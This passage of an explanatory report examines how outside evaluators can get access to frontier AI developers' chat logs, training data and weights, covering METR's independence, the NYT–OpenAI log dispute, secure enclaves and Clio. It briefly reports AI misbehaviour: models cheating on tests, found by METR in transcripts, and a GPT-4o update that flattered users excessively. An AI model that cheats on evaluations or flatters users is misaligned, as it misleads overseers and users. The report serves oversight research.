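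The objection about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR needs the companies' continued cooperation, and it admits that this need affected how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and which redactions it chose to contest.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and its wording less informative than it should have been. But in its reviews of the 2025 sabotage report, the Opus 4.6 report, and the R&D sections of the February and August reports, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low. It may have agreed because the risk was low, so these cases don't show whether METR would reject a company's main conclusion if the evidence contradicted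 it.

Readers can put more trust in a report that lists which of the evaluator's requests were refused, describes the redacted evidence and mentions disagreement within the team. METR's acceleration assessment usefully disclosed that METR's staff were not unanimous and how far the estimate moved under other assumptions. A second evaluator who independently analyzed the same evidence would be an even better check, but OpenAI's four evaluators will provide few such checks because they mostly have different subjects.

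### Legal powers to demand access

A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or decline to renew it. A law signed in July 2026 will make Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, the 13 months until then will bring about as much progress as 26 months did before.

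The European Union already has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model, either when this material is not enough to judge the provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can now face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

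These powers solve the problem of withdrawal but not the problem of publication. The Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets, so an evaluation could give the AI Office raw evidence that the public never sees. The provision on access mentions source code but not weights, training data or transcripts, so the Office may have to argue that it needs these for a particular evaluation. It would also need people who know what to ask for, and METR already gives it technical assistance.

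## What are the costs of raw access, and can they be reduced?

Companies that withhold raw material usually cite users' privacy, legal risk, security or trade secrets, and all of these concerns have some basis. But most of the documented damage came from insiders or from material that reached the general public, and very little from outside evaluators working under an agreement. That record is weak reassurance, because few evaluators have had deep access.

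### Chat logs

The clearest harm from shared logs came in 2006, when AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for people with her surname. Chatbot conversations can reveal even more. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied conversations that users had agreed to share. They found personal information in 48% of translation requests. They also found sexual preferences and drug habits, which software that looks for names and addresses would miss.

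In its copyright case against OpenAI, the *New York Times* is seeking ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduces its articles. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The *Times* and the other publishers in the case later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, drawn at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024.

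OpenAI then changed its mind and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that even by the publishers' account, at most 0.006% of the sample, or 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, might show verbatim copying. The publishers refused the offer. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a federal judge upheld an order for the full sample in January 2026. OpenAI's search could have found copied articles, but it would have missed false stories that ChatGPT attributed to the *Times* unless someone had thought to look for those too.

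In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) write that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the version it delivered, or about 950 per conversation. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called the data "unusable." In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

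The publishers also allege that the sample is skewed. OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the selected chats, some because it had deleted the originals and others because of a processing error. The publishers say this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

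OpenAI now relies on the sample of 20 million chats that it resisted handing over. In an October brief summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the sample. That is about one per 830,000 chats, so someone who read 10,000 at random would have had roughly a 1% chance of seeing one. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample at all. As of November 2, the court had not decided whether training on the articles was fair use (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

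Nobody has publicly reported a leak of these chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls that limit what the publishers' side can copy or print. But the case affected ordinary users, because in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. The general obligation ended on September 26, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting some logs despite the order.

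### Training data

A researcher who downloads a dataset may commit a crime without knowing it. LAION-5B contained links to child abuse images, and other datasets contain the images themselves. In 2025, 404 Media reported that Google had suspended the account of an app developer who had uploaded NudeNet, a dataset used in academic research, without knowing that it included such images. Thiel avoided this problem in the LAION search by leaving verification to organizations legally authorized to do it.

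Developers also risk lawsuits if they reveal the sources of their training data. In June 2025, a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer may keep its data private partly to protect itself from copyright liability. This cost to the company is real but a poor argument for secrecy, since the authors whose books were pirated had a legitimate claim.

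### Weights

Companies can't recall leaked weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models.

People have also retrained released models for harmful purposes. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 11,108 AI-generated images from one dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them illegal under UK law. It found that offenders were using openly available image generators, which they could run and retrain on their own computers. No one is publicly known to have used a retrained language model to carry out a biological attack, one of the main fears about releasing more capable models.

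Even grey-box access can reveal something about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this by using OpenAI's public interface to recover the last layer of two small models for under $20. The last layer is only a small part of each model, and OpenAI then restricted the features that had made the attack possible.

### Internal documents

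Documents from inside a company can embarrass it without revealing how its technology works. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, who wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive." His statement may hurt OpenAI in court, but it would not help a competitor build a model.

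In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files that contained trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Ding was an employee, but some evaluators now have similar access. Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. No such case is publicly known, though it would be hard to detect.

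### Viewing in a secure room

In this arrangement, the company puts the material on computers in a room it controls, and visitors search it there. They can take out notes or results only after the company has checked them.

OpenAI set up a room like this in San Francisco so that the publishers could search its training data. According to the News Plaintiffs, their lawyers and experts had to fly across the country, and they faced nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. OpenAI declined to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. Later, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI says the publishers had requested the change that caused the loss, had stored their results on a temporary drive, and needed only to run the searches again. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating searches that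 OpenAI would run itself.

The UK has had more success with telecommunications equipment. From 2010, security-cleared engineers examined Huawei's source code at a dedicated center in Banbury. Their oversight board reported in 2019 that one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same security library, a sign of poor engineering. But the engineers could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had inspected.

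Researchers working in a room can still make discoveries that depend on reading or searching, such as finding leaked test questions or the documents that exposed the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game. Discoveries that require large amounts of computing power or months of trial and error are harder to make there. Other researchers can't repeat the work without an invitation.

### Experiments on a model that stays on the server

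Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US project, already offers something close to this for open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 405B:

1. The researcher writes code on an ordinary computer, specifying which activations to read or change.
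2. Software converts the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server that holds the model.
3. The server runs the model and carries out the operations along the way.
4. It sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

Someone could try to smuggle out the weights disguised as results, so the operator of a closed model would have to limit how much data leaves. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a day, copying them would take about 140 days.

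The same limit would affect honest research. The main activations from all 80 layers of this model take up about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for a million tokens of transcripts. The researcher would therefore have to run a probe on the server and download only its scores. Those scores are enough for Anthropic's test for sleeper agents, and for most of what Goyal and colleagues gained from hidden layers.

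The project shows that the engineering works, but not that companies will accept the risk for their own models. A company that hosts the experiments can also read the researcher's code and so learn what the researcher is testing for.

### Sending the code to the data

Researchers can analyze private data without ever seeing it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, uses roughly these steps:

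1. The company provides fake data in the same format as the real data.
2. The researcher writes an analysis and tests it on the fake data.
3. The company reviews the code and runs it on the real data.
4. The company checks the result and releases it to the researcher.

OpenMined tried this with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, in a project linked to the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies on online extremist content. Outside researchers studied the sites' recommendation systems without receiving users' data. The project aimed to test the method, and social media recommendations are simpler to analyze than conversations.

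The main weakness of queries is that they return only what the researcher asks for. Suppose a researcher asks how many of a million chats mention weapons, and the answer is 1,200. The answer would be the same whether the other 998,800 chats were all harmless or 5,000 of them showed the model encouraging users' delusions. In the second case, someone who read 1,000 random chats from the logs would see about five chats like these.

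OpenAI made this kind of mistake with its own tests. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Its standard test results had looked good, but no pre-release test specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about training data. Checking whether a dataset contains a particular item could expose a copyright violation, but is probably not enough for a comprehensive search for harmful content.

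Exact counts can also expose individuals. If a researcher asks how many users in a town discussed HIV, then repeats the query without one person, the difference reveals whether that person did. The standard defense, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer. A common version draws the noise from a distribution with this typical size:

standard deviation = √2 / ε

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and each person can change the count by at most one, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14. This hardly matters for a count of 10,000. But a true count of zero would come back as five or more about 30% of the time, so the noise could hide a handful of serious failures.

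### Hiding the test and the model from each other

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train on them, and because questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues cite the risk of training as the reason ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 only on its "semi-private" questions and held back its most closely guarded ones. Evaluators also need to know whether a company has swapped in a different model, which Meta did on LMArena with Llama 4 Maverick.

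A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, can address both problems. The chip produces a signed statement of which program is running, and both sides check it. The company then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The program runs the test inside the enclave and outputs only the results that both sides agreed to release.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute piloted testing in secure enclaves in 2024, using GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. The method worked, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, as Charnock and colleagues point out. In October 2025, a group of academics published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protections on current server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment.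 The attacker needs physical access to the server, which an AI company has if it hosts the test, so a neutral host would be safer for the evaluator.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights or asking outsiders to trust a chip. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, then proves that each answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 answers would take about 104 days on the same hardware, and leading models are much larger.

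These methods work well for producing a score on a fixed test. They are much less suitable for investigations like METR's, which found cheating by reading transcripts. The two sides could agree to release transcripts from the enclave, but the company might then see the evaluator's questions.

### Automated summaries of chats

Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

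1. A model extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real chats, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless on its own, so a person reading individual chats could easily have missed the pattern. Anthropic also used Clio to find that its safety filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted résumé help.

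Clio can therefore find some problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a fixed query can't, but it will miss rare ones. For example, the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its security-test transcripts would probably have fallen below Clio's minimum group size. The first step can also discard important details. Anthropic runs Clio and decides what to publish, so outsiders still receive a curated summary. Clio also lacks the mathematical guarantee of privacy that differential privacy offers.

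### Matching access to the question

Companies argue that deeper access increases risk and takes up the time of skilled staff. Charnock and colleagues accept both points. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters could learn how to bypass them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, escorts, audit trails and non-disclosure agreements. A company can limit the burden on its staff by following a standard procedure and appointing one person to deal with evaluators.

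Removing personal details may take less labor than companies suggest. The News Plaintiffs quote an OpenAI engineer's estimate that one person would need three to four working days, spread over three to four weeks, to remove them from 20 million chats. That estimate excludes computing costs and the work of retrieving the chats, and Judge Wang called the resulting set unusable.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators only as much access as the risk warrants. AL1 (black-box access) might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while AL2 might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 (white-box access) would be for the largest advances or for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation's result. This would keep the most sensitive access rare, and it makes more sense than applying a single rule to every model.

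But someone has to choose the level before the test, when nobody knows what the test will show. A company could sincerely call an update minor and be wrong. Levels tied to a release would also not cover models used only inside a company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
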